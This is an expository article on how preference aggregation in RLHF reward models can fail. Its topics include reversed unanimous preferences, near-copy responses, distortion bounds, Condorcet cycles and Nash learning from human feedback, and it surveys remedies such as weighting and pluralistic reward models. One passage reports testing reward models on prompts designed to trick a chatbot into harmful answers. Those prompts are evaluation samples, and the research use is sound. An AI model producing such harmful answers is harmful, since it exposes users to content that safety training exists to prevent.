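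| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.57 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.007 |

All three residents prefer S to R. The first two like its extra detail slightly more than they dislike its weaker support for closure, and the third likes the weaker support. Yet the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at weights of about 0.27 and 0.30, which put S below R, so the model predicts that only 49.8% of raters prefer S.

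The model would put S first only if the weight on detail were more than 2.5 times the weight on support. Weights of 0.48 on detail and 0.16 on support, which are the first two residents' weights scaled down, would be enough. They would lower the average loss on the pair S and R by 0.0045 but raise the total on the other five pairs by 0.0073, so training does not lead to them. With only P, Q and R, two weights could produce any gaps between the scores, so the conflict would not arise.

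In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare the situation to spending a limited budget. The residents disagree about the other five pairs, so large reward gaps on those pairs increase the loss, which keeps the weights small. Pairs whose features differ a lot, or differ in a common direction, have the most influence on how training sets these small weights. S and R have almost the same features, so their pair has very little influence.

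The failure also shows when we compare the learned weights with the residents' own. The learned weights equal 0.10 times the first two residents' weights minus 0.17 times the third's, so the third resident's preferences count against a response. A linear reward respects every possible unanimous preference only if its weights are a mixture of the raters' weights with no negative shares.

The reversal in this example would do little harm. With $\beta = 0.1$, training the chatbot would raise the odds of R over S by only about 8%, and the two responses are nearly the same. In the published proof, the pair that raters rank unanimously is also a response and its near-copy. The theorem shows that training can reverse a unanimous preference, but not how much the raters would lose.

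Majority labels do not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that training a linear model on these labels makes it agree with the majority on every pair whenever some set of weights can. But they also prove that any linear method using only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, because those labels don't record which votes were unanimous.

Their own method builds the ranking from the top down. For each place, it chooses the response with the most majority wins among those that some weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This guarantees both properties, but it replaces ordinary training with a long series of separate optimisation problems.

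### More flexible models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making a reward model more flexible than a linear one is not enough to prevent the failure. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a case with two features and three raters in which training reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer, at any fixed width of two or more and with a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

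In these results, the model is fixed first and the responses are then chosen to make it fail. The polynomial construction uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses for degree $k$, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Making a more flexible model fail in this way therefore takes a larger, more carefully arranged set of responses. This is somewhat reassuring, but real reward models have to score far more responses than these, and nobody arranges those responses to make the model succeed.

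The same paper finds that the choice of comparisons can prevent such contradictions. A comparison's direction and length are those of the difference between the two responses' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores one response above another whenever all raters prefer it, even if nobody compared the two. The only other condition is that at least two raters have different directions of preference.

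With perfectly even data, the weights that minimise the loss cannot contradict a unanimous preference. Each rater's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector and its angle to that rater's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the learned weights contradicted a unanimous preference, tilting them towards the direction everyone prefers, while keeping their length the same, would reduce their angle to every rater's weights. That would lower the loss for every rater, so the original weights could not have minimised it.

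Spreading the directions evenly is not enough if the differences vary in length. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough in practice. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of features, so covering every direction evenly is probably infeasible, though a developer could still correct the worst imbalances.

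Even coverage doesn't make a linear model follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the model should follow them. If 51% of raters share one set of weights and 49% share another, a model that follows every majority must adopt the first set entirely, then switch to the second if two raters in a hundred change sides, so a mixture of the two may be better.

The voters Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind are the principles in a written constitution, because unanimity may seem too rare among real raters to matter. If the voters are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, there are only three and they will often agree. The failure would then mean that a response gets a lower reward than another even though it is better by all three principles.

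### How often training reverses a unanimous choice

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured the failure on real preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements. A general-purpose text model supplied 768 features for each statement, and the researchers fitted linear rewards to 500 groups at a time. The table gives the share of preferences that each method reversed:

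| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest correction, plus a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The last two methods are their own. Unlike Ge and colleagues, they do not assume that a linear reward can satisfy everyone's unanimous preferences. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, for example, no linear reward can put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add an individual correction $\varepsilon_y$ to each response's reward:

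$$r(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

They then minimize the total correction needed for the rewards to agree with all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. A new response has no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training. The third method therefore adds a penalty whenever the linear part alone ranks a pair incorrectly or gives its two responses scores that are too close. All the percentages in the table are for the linear part alone.

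The 2.24% reversal rate could arise because no linear reward fits those preferences, or because one does and training with the Bradley–Terry loss fails to find it. Since the third method reversed only 0.44% with the same features, the loss appears responsible for about four-fifths of the reversals. However, the researchers counted reversals in the same rankings they used for fitting, so the results do not show which method would do better on new statements. With only five people in a group, some unanimous votes will also occur by chance.

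No comparable measurement seems to exist for reward models whose developers train the whole network. Such training changes the features as well as the weights, a case that neither the theorems nor this experiment covers. It may make reversals rarer, but no one has shown that it prevents them.

### Adding a copy of a losing response

The second failure does not depend on limited flexibility. It happens even if the model can give every response any score, because the Borda rule itself is sensitive to copies. Suppose 20 residents rank three responses:

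| Number of residents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | Y, X, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X |
| 5 | Z, X, Y |
| 1 | Z, Y, X |

X beats Y by 12 votes to 8 and Z by 11 to 9, while Y beats Z by 14 to 6. Now suppose the chatbot writes Z again with one adjective changed, and the residents treat the two versions as equal:

| | Average win rate with one Z | Average win rate with two Zs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.575 | 0.567 |
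| Y | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.375 | 0.417 |

Y now comes first, although no resident has changed their mind and X still beats every other response in a direct contest. X gains 0.20 on Y from the contest between them, but Y gains 0.15 on X from each version of Z, because more residents prefer Y to Z than prefer X to Z. Two versions of Z therefore gain Y 0.30, which is enough to overcome X's advantage.

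In the reward model, X's lead of 0.07 over Y becomes a deficit of 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chatbot that started out equally likely to write X and Y would end up writing X about twice as often as Y under the original lead, but Y almost three times as often as X under the deficit. Majority labels would keep X first here, since it wins all its contests. But if three responses beat one another in a cycle, copying one of them can decide the winner under majority labels too.

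Sampled text contains many such copies. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer to a prompt. Each kind can appear in many wordings, orders and lengths, so the number of versions that end up in the dataset is largely an accident of sampling and filtering. A developer can easily find and merge exact copies, but deciding when two paraphrases are the same answer is harder.

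In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that when someone adds a near-copy of a response, a reward model should give the two almost the same reward and barely change all the earlier rewards. The closer the copy, the smaller the changes should be. They prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not meet this requirement, even with an exact copy and unlimited data.

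*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related problem in trained reward models: their scores match people's average ratings less well when people consider the responses about equally good, and the models can give such responses quite different scores. This suggests that responses with similar approval may not get similar rewards, although it is not a test with near-copies.

### Giving crowded responses less weight

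Procaccia and colleagues correct for copies by giving each response a weight $w(y)$. They represent responses as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. The weight of $y$ is the share of the whole space that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other response in the dataset. A response with many close neighbours has a small region to itself and so gets a small weight. The loss becomes

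$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The second term is a weighted version of the usual penalty on large scores. If the responses are spread evenly, all the weights are equal and the ranking is the same as in ordinary training.

Suppose X, Y and Z each start with a third of the space. If an exact copy of Z is added, the two versions split Z's third and get a sixth each. Together they count as much as one response against X and Y, so X again leads by 0.575 to 0.55. In general, the weighted loss ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that it passes their test for near-copies.

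They also tried it on a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of rater:

| Share of raters | Likes most | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which nearly duplicate the ones about food. With ordinary training, the highest average reward moved from romance to art, because 70% of these raters prefer art to food in the rankings, but only 40% prefer romance to food. With the weighted loss, the average rewards hardly changed.

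The researchers designed this case to show the problem, using simulated raters and sharply separated topics, and say that it doesn't show how often copies matter in practice. The theorem also needs many comparisons of every pair, whereas a newly written response in a real dataset may appear in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option.

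The correction also depends on how the developer measures similarity. The proof assumes that raters value similar responses almost equally. This assumption would fail if the measure treated "close the street" and "do not close the street" as similar because they share most of their words. A strange response, even a bad one, can get a large weight because nothing else resembles it. The weights also depend on where the developer draws the boundaries of the space, though the Paris results were similar for several choices of boundary.

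Other weighting schemes also involve compromises. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) finds that some reasonable requirements for such schemes conflict. A scheme that satisfies one strong form of protection against copies, along with another basic requirement, must give individual points very different weights in two almost identical sets.

For the high street, the developer would have to decide whether a plan to close it completely and a plan that exempts delivery vans count as one answer. A commuter might see no important difference, while a shopkeeper might support one and oppose the other. If the plans score as very similar, they share one answer's weight, and the shopkeeper's distinction has less effect on which response wins.

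## What is lost when a group's comparisons become one score?

The shopkeeper may also care about the high street far more than the commuter does, but when they each compare two responses, the dataset records one vote from each. Suppose ten residents could say what each response is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of six residents | 0.6 | 0.5 |
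| Each of the other four | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If all ten choose the response they value more, A wins by six votes to four, although B's average value is nearly twice A's. With only two responses, the Borda rule agrees with majority voting, so it also picks A.

Real raters sometimes hesitate between responses, which gives some information about how strongly they prefer one. Suppose each resident follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, so that someone who values A at $a$ and B at $b$ chooses A with probability $\sigma(\eta(a-b))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. With $\eta = 5$, the six residents who prefer A by only 0.1 choose it 62% of the time, while the other four choose B 99% of the time, so B wins with 62% of the votes. A wins only if $\eta$ is above 16, when the six choose A at least five times out of six.

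### Why more votes do not reveal the average

Votes still can't identify the response with the highest average value, because $\sigma$ flattens out. With $\eta = 5$, raising someone's preference for B from 0 to 0.1 adds 12 percentage points to their chance of choosing it. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than half a point. Here are three towns whose votes look the same:

| Residents | Votes for B | B's lead in average value |
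|---|---|---|
| All value A and B equally | 50% | 0 |
| 20% value B more by 1, and 80% value A more by 0.1 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 20% value A more by 1, and 80% value B more by 0.1 | 50% | −0.12 |

The last two votes differ from 50% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a tiny change to the gaps would remove the difference. Even with unlimited votes, one from each anonymous resident, a developer could not tell which town they came from. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises for every formula linking values to votes except a straight line. If the chance of choosing B rose in a straight line with the gap in value, B's share of the vote would reveal its average lead. Shirali and colleagues likewise prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward.

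### Distortion

A method that can't find the best response might still find one that is nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how far short it can fall. Let $W(y)$ be the average value of response $y$ to the population, which is the mean from the family of welfare formulas used for group statements. For a policy, $W$ averages over the responses it writes. The distortion of a method is

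$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\max_y W(y)}{W(\text{policy the method produces})}$$

with unlimited comparisons and all values between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Choosing A for the ten residents gives a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or 1.9, and the distortion is the highest such ratio that any population can produce.

If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

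$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Bradley–Terry reward learning does worse. Even if nothing limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, its distortion is above $D$, though no more than $D^2$. When $\eta$ is large, $D$ is about $\eta/2$, and the distortion of reward learning is at least about $\eta$.

To get a feel for $\eta$, consider how often a rater would choose a response worth 0 to them over one worth 1:

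| Chance of choosing the worse response | $\eta$ | Best possible guarantee, $D$ | Upper bound for reward learning, $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse, because errors that are more frequent on close calls reveal which calls are close. A rater who never errs gives the same answer whether the gap between two responses is 0.01 or 1.

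The proof that no method can beat $D$ uses a population like the three towns. A small minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at the same tiny amount. If the minority is the right size, the vote on every pair of responses splits evenly, so a method can only guess which response is special. The special response is still worth $D$ times as much on average as any other, because tiny preferences fall where $\sigma$ is steepest and so count for more in the vote relative to their size. With $\eta = 4.60$, the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 at 0 and averages 0.107 between 0 and 4.60, and the ratio of the two is $D$, or 2.34.

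RLHF can do far worse if the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Suppose nearly everyone values a favourite response at 1 and a runner-up at $1/\eta$, while a tiny minority values only a niche response. If most comparisons involve the favourite, both other responses usually lose, but the minority's choices can make the niche response lose slightly less often and so score higher than the runner-up. If the starting model almost never writes the favourite, a policy that has to stay close to that model can't write it often either, so RLHF favours the niche response over the runner-up. In examples like this, the distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$. It has no limit if the developer can draw the two responses in a pair together instead of independently.

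These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when the compared responses differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion can be when the starting model writes the compared responses, which is closer to ordinary practice. In a 2026 follow-up, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that, in the words of their title, "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner".

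### When majorities form a circle

A single score can also fail to represent which of two responses a group prefers. Suppose three equal blocs of residents rank responses A, B and C differently, from best to worst: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of residents prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

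Each response has an average win rate of 50%, so the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is always two to one. Training on majority labels leads to the same tie because each response wins one comparison and loses one.

When all responses have equal scores, the formula for the best policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so a chatbot that wrote A 90% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in practice, randomness in training will probably give one response a slightly higher reward. If $\beta = 0.01$, an accidental lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds in that response's favour by about 148.

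Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Scores put responses in order, and an order can't contain a cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities themselves form an order, and a developer can assign scores that follow it. However, ordinary training may not find those scores. The ten residents who ranked three responses had no cycle, yet their reward model put B above A, against the majority.

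### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem applies to any training method that turns people's rankings of three or more responses into an order of scores. Unless such a method always follows one person, it must break at least one of Arrow's other conditions. Idealised reward learning, like the Borda rule, breaks the condition that the order of each pair must depend only on people's views of that pair. Majority voting on each pair meets that condition, but with the three blocs it produces a cycle instead of an order. Changing the loss function cannot avoid this problem as long as the method uses only rankings and returns a ranking.

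The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally bad. Nor does it imply that every group causes problems, since many groups have no cycle. There are also two ways to avoid the theorem's limits. One is to measure how strongly people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers, who showed that averaging becomes possible once values are comparable between people. The other is to choose at random among several responses instead of ranking them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that only one such rule, maximal lotteries, satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice.

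### A game between two policies

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in a majority vote. We can find it for the three blocs using a game in which two players each pick a response. A player's payoff is the share of residents who prefer their response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. Between any two of the three responses, the winner leads by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

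Let one player write A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Their average payoff depends on what the opponent writes:

| Opponent always writes | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A | $(c-b)/3$ |
| B | $(a-c)/3$ |
| C | $(b-a)/3$ |

The three payoffs add up to zero, so if any of them is positive, another is negative, which the opponent can exploit. The player is safe only if all three are zero, which requires $a=b=c=1/3$. This is also the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors, for the same reason.

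The results are less intuitive when the majorities are unequal. In the earlier cycle of seven residents, Close beat Weekends by 5 to 2, Weekends beat Trial by 5 to 2, and Trial beat Close by 4 to 3. The Schulze method chose Close. The maximal lottery picks Close and Trial with probability 3/7 each, and Weekends with probability 1/7. Trial has the lowest average win rate, but it gets a high probability because it is the only statement that beats Close.

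A chatbot has too many possible responses to list in a table. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, plays the same game with whole policies. The developer trains a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. It gives no score to either response on its own. The policy $\pi$ then trains against an opponent $\pi'$, usually drawn from versions of itself, to solve

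$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\; P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, and the other terms penalise both players for moving away from the starting model. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Without the penalties, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

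For the ten residents with no cycle, suppose again that the starting model wrote all three responses equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, NLHF writes A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. With $\beta = 0.01$, it almost always writes A, the Condorcet winner. RLHF moved towards B instead. (The same $\beta$ is a stronger restraint in NLHF, whose payoffs can't exceed 1.)

### Why the game gives the best guarantee

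The proof that NLHF achieves the best possible distortion is short. Let $L = 0.25$ be the slope of $\sigma$ at 0, and let $\ell$ be its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Since $\sigma$ flattens out, Gölz and colleagues can draw straight lines above and below the relevant part of the curve, which gives

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,W(y) - \ell\,W(z)\big)$$

for any two responses. The same holds on average for two policies. At equilibrium, the NLHF policy gets at least half the votes against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average value. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so $L\,W(\text{NLHF})$ is at least $\ell\,W(\text{best})$. The best policy is therefore worth at most $L/\ell$ times as much as the NLHF policy, and $L/\ell$ is $D$.

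The Borda rule compares each response with a randomly drawn alternative rather than directly with the best one. The proof for reward learning therefore has to use the inequality twice, which produces the $D^2$. The guarantee for NLHF also holds when the policy has to stay near the starting model, if we compare it with the best policy that moves no further from that model.

NLHF does not measure strength of preference, however. If the ten residents at the start of this section always choose the response they value more, NLHF selects A and gets an average value of 0.36 when 0.70 was available. But it avoids the additional losses that reward learning causes.

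NLHF also does not generally protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, without the penalties and barring ties, it mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. So if 51% of residents prefer A to every alternative, NLHF produces A every time, although Liu and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. Unlike Borda, maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies of a response, but Halpern and colleagues note that even extremely close near-copies can change them.

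### Experiments, costs and real cycles

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared NLHF with RLHF in controlled experiments. Models trained to follow maximal lotteries supported the majority's choice and were more robust to irrelevant alternatives. When preferences were cyclic, the models wrote each of the three options about a third of the time. These results confirm that training can carry out the voting rule, but not that people prefer the chatbots it produces.

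The method also requires more computation. A reward model needs 16 evaluations to rank 16 drafts, while a preference model needs 120 to compare every pair. The chatbot is trained against an opponent that changes during training, instead of against a fixed scorer. A developer who wants to know why the chatbot favours a response has no single score to inspect.

Whether NLHF's benefits outweigh this drawback depends partly on how common cycles are. If three people rank three responses completely at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, but it rises quickly with more responses. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater builds a ranking by drawing responses at random, in proportion to fixed, bounded weights. Under this assumption, with at least three raters, a cycle among some of the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists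 falls towards zero. With three raters, it roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples, and it falls faster with more raters.

Real opinions are less random than this. People have reasons in common for their preferences, and a few responses may be clearly better than the rest. A cycle among poor responses matters little if one good response beats them all.

Few studies directly measure how often group preferences form cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of 57 subjects on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and the candidates were language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples made from ratings of chatbot responses. The researchers built these cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, so the examples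 show that cycles are possible but not how often they occur.

The Habermas Machine data put an upper limit on how common cycles were. Nasipuri and colleagues' best method reversed 1.72% of majority preferences there. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so each group with a cycle must have at least one reversal among its six pairs of statements. At most about one group in ten can therefore have had a cycle. Larger sets of responses would offer more opportunities for cycles, but for a handful of drafts, losing information about the strength of preferences looks like the more common problem.

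### Asking each rater two questions

Collecting more ordinary votes is not enough to measure strength of preference. Even when each rater makes several comparisons, the lower bound $D$ still applies to any method that gives a response that loses every head-to-head vote no more than an equal share of probability. These methods include Borda and maximal lotteries. To do better, a method has to use information about which answers came from the same person.

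Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how many answers per person are enough. They assume that a response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction. They also assume that every rater's list of weights $\theta$, seen as an arrow, has length 1. One comparison per rater then reveals the average weights, and so the response with the highest average value:

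$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,Q(q)\,q\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a random direction, and $Q(q)$ is the share of raters who prefer the response that lies further in that direction. The constant $c_d$ depends only on the number of features $d$. The formula works because each rater favours the half of all directions centred on that rater's weights, so the average of those directions points the same way as the weights.

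This is consistent with the finding that comparisons can't reveal average value, because it assumes weights of length 1, which give everyone the same total strength of preference. A resident who cares little about the high street must then care more about something else, and comparisons on other topics can reveal it. The assumption rules out a resident who cares more about everything than others do.

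Even then, one comparison per person does not show how value is spread across the group. In one hypothetical town, half the residents want a street closed, half want it open, and nobody cares how detailed a response is. In another, half want detailed responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about the street. Every possible comparison splits both towns evenly, yet a response that recommends closing the street would divide the first town and leave the second indifferent.

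Two questions per resident are enough to distinguish the towns. Each resident first compares a detailed case for closing the street with a short case for keeping it open, then a short case for closing it with a detailed case for keeping it open. Residents who care about the street choose the same side both times, while those who care about detail switch. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer could apply any welfare formula, including one that penalises inequality. A single question is enough if raters also report whether their preference is strong, which many datasets already record. The comparisons would still have to cover every direction, though, as with the guarantees for unanimous preferences.

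Letting raters say they have no preference might help too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether apparent disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. Halpern and colleagues also cite Chidambaram and colleagues, who found that one comparison per person has similar limits when raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

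### Best of three

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, show that asking raters to choose the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, reveals which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among three responses. If the three appeal to people independently, a third of raters will choose each one as the best. But if two are near-copies that appeal to the same people, half will choose the other one, even though the votes on pairs are the same in both cases.

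The researchers assume that the value people place on each response follows a bell curve, and that these values can be correlated across responses. They prove that the correlations can be determined from people's choices of the best of three responses, but never from comparisons of two. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, which is close to the minimum possible. However, if the rarest ranking of any three responses becomes half as common, the number of choices in their guarantee rises by a factor of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

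The tests gave the model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two other items that person preferred. On artificial data where only the correlations were informative, accuracy was 79% after training on best-of-three choices and 50% after training on pairs. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, accuracy was 68%, compared with about 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations, and on films and jokes the two models were nearly equal. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to some items being more popular than others, which the standard model already captures.

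Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of items. For the best two-item menu, the standard model picked two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The model that included correlations replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but pleases people who are less fond of tuna.

### Timing the choice

Recording response times would require no extra questions. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold $b$ in favour of one. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in their values, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick decision. If we ignore response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with $\eta = 2b$.

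For the ten residents with $\eta = 5$, the average decision time follows from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The six residents whose values differ by 0.1 take about 2.5 times as long to choose, on average, as the four whose values differ by 1. Echenique and colleagues use these response times to weight each vote. For very quick choices, the weight is close to $b/t$, where $t$ is the time taken, so faster votes count for more. They prove that the average of the weighted votes approaches the true average difference in value, even if every rater is anonymous and votes only once. Under their assumptions, including that values are weighted sums of features, the distortion falls to 1 with enough data.

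In a test on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later, one method used only the votes and the other also used response times. Both estimated how much the average person cared about amount and delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from votes alone pointed about 6.5 degrees away from the average of people's individual estimates, and the estimate with response times about 3.6 degrees away. The improvement was in the direction the theory predicts, but it mattered little in practice here because votes alone were already quite accurate.

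Choosing between two chatbot responses is harder to time because a rater has to read both, and long responses take longer whatever the rater thinks of them. Echenique and colleagues suggest a correction for time not spent deciding, but nobody can test it on standard preference datasets because they do not record how long raters took. The main theory also gives everyone the same threshold $b$. A resident who is unusually careful would take longer over every choice and would be weighted as if their preferences were weak.

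## Should a divided group get one reward model or several?

A developer who knew exactly how strongly each resident felt would still have a divided town. Seven of the ten residents want response A, the recommendation to close the high street, and three want the balanced response B. A chatbot trained hard on one reward model almost always writes A, so the same three people lose whenever they ask. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more than one score for each response, and they lead to very different chatbots:

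| Method | What the chatbot writes | Average chance that a resident gets the response they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | A almost always | 70% |
| A distribution of scores, judged by its low end | Whichever response divides raters less | 70% or 30% |
| One reward model per group, trained for the worse-off group | A and B equally often | 50% |
| A set of reward models weighted to match the vote | A 70% of the time, B 30% | 58% |
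| A policy that gives each bloc its share | A 70% of the time, B 30% | 58% |
| One reward model per person | A for the seven, B for the three | 100% |

The figures assume that optimisation is strong, that predictions are accurate, and that A is worth as much to each of the seven as B is to each of the three. When the chatbot writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, people get the response they prefer 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time on average. Because the chatbot doesn't know who is asking, mixing responses gives fewer people what they want than always writing A, but the three who prefer B sometimes get it.

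### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their proof about the Borda rule, keeps a single model but changes its output. In one version, the model gives each response a bell curve of scores, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma(A)^2+\sigma(B)^2}}\right)$$

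where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. Another version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed list of scores.

For a 70% vote, the fraction has to equal 0.52, which many combinations of means and spreads achieve. A might have a spread of 1 and B none, or the reverse. Only comparisons with other responses can distinguish these cases. The difference matters if the developer ranks responses by a low percentile of their scores, a cautious rule that penalises disagreement. With B's mean set to 0, A's mean is 0.52. If A is the divisive response, its 1st percentile is −1.80 and B's is 0, so B wins. If B is the divisive response, its 1st percentile is −2.33 and A wins. The method therefore protects people from disputed responses whether those people are in the minority or the majority.

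Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not give the model the standard used for each pair. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses and how much from hidden disagreement. The responses explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that a dataset mixes different standards.

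Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32% when answers were ranked by their mean score and 13% when they were ranked by the 1st percentile, with the same accuracy on ordinary questions, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. Caution is a sensible way to settle a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it works less well for the high street, because a few residents who hate a proposal could block it. The researchers note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

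### Training for the worst-off group

Sometimes a minority has far more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Ordinary training would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would benefit the majority only a little but greatly harm the students who need it.

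Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to protect such groups without knowing in advance who belongs to them. The developer picks a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The system assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, but no demographic information. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

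$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

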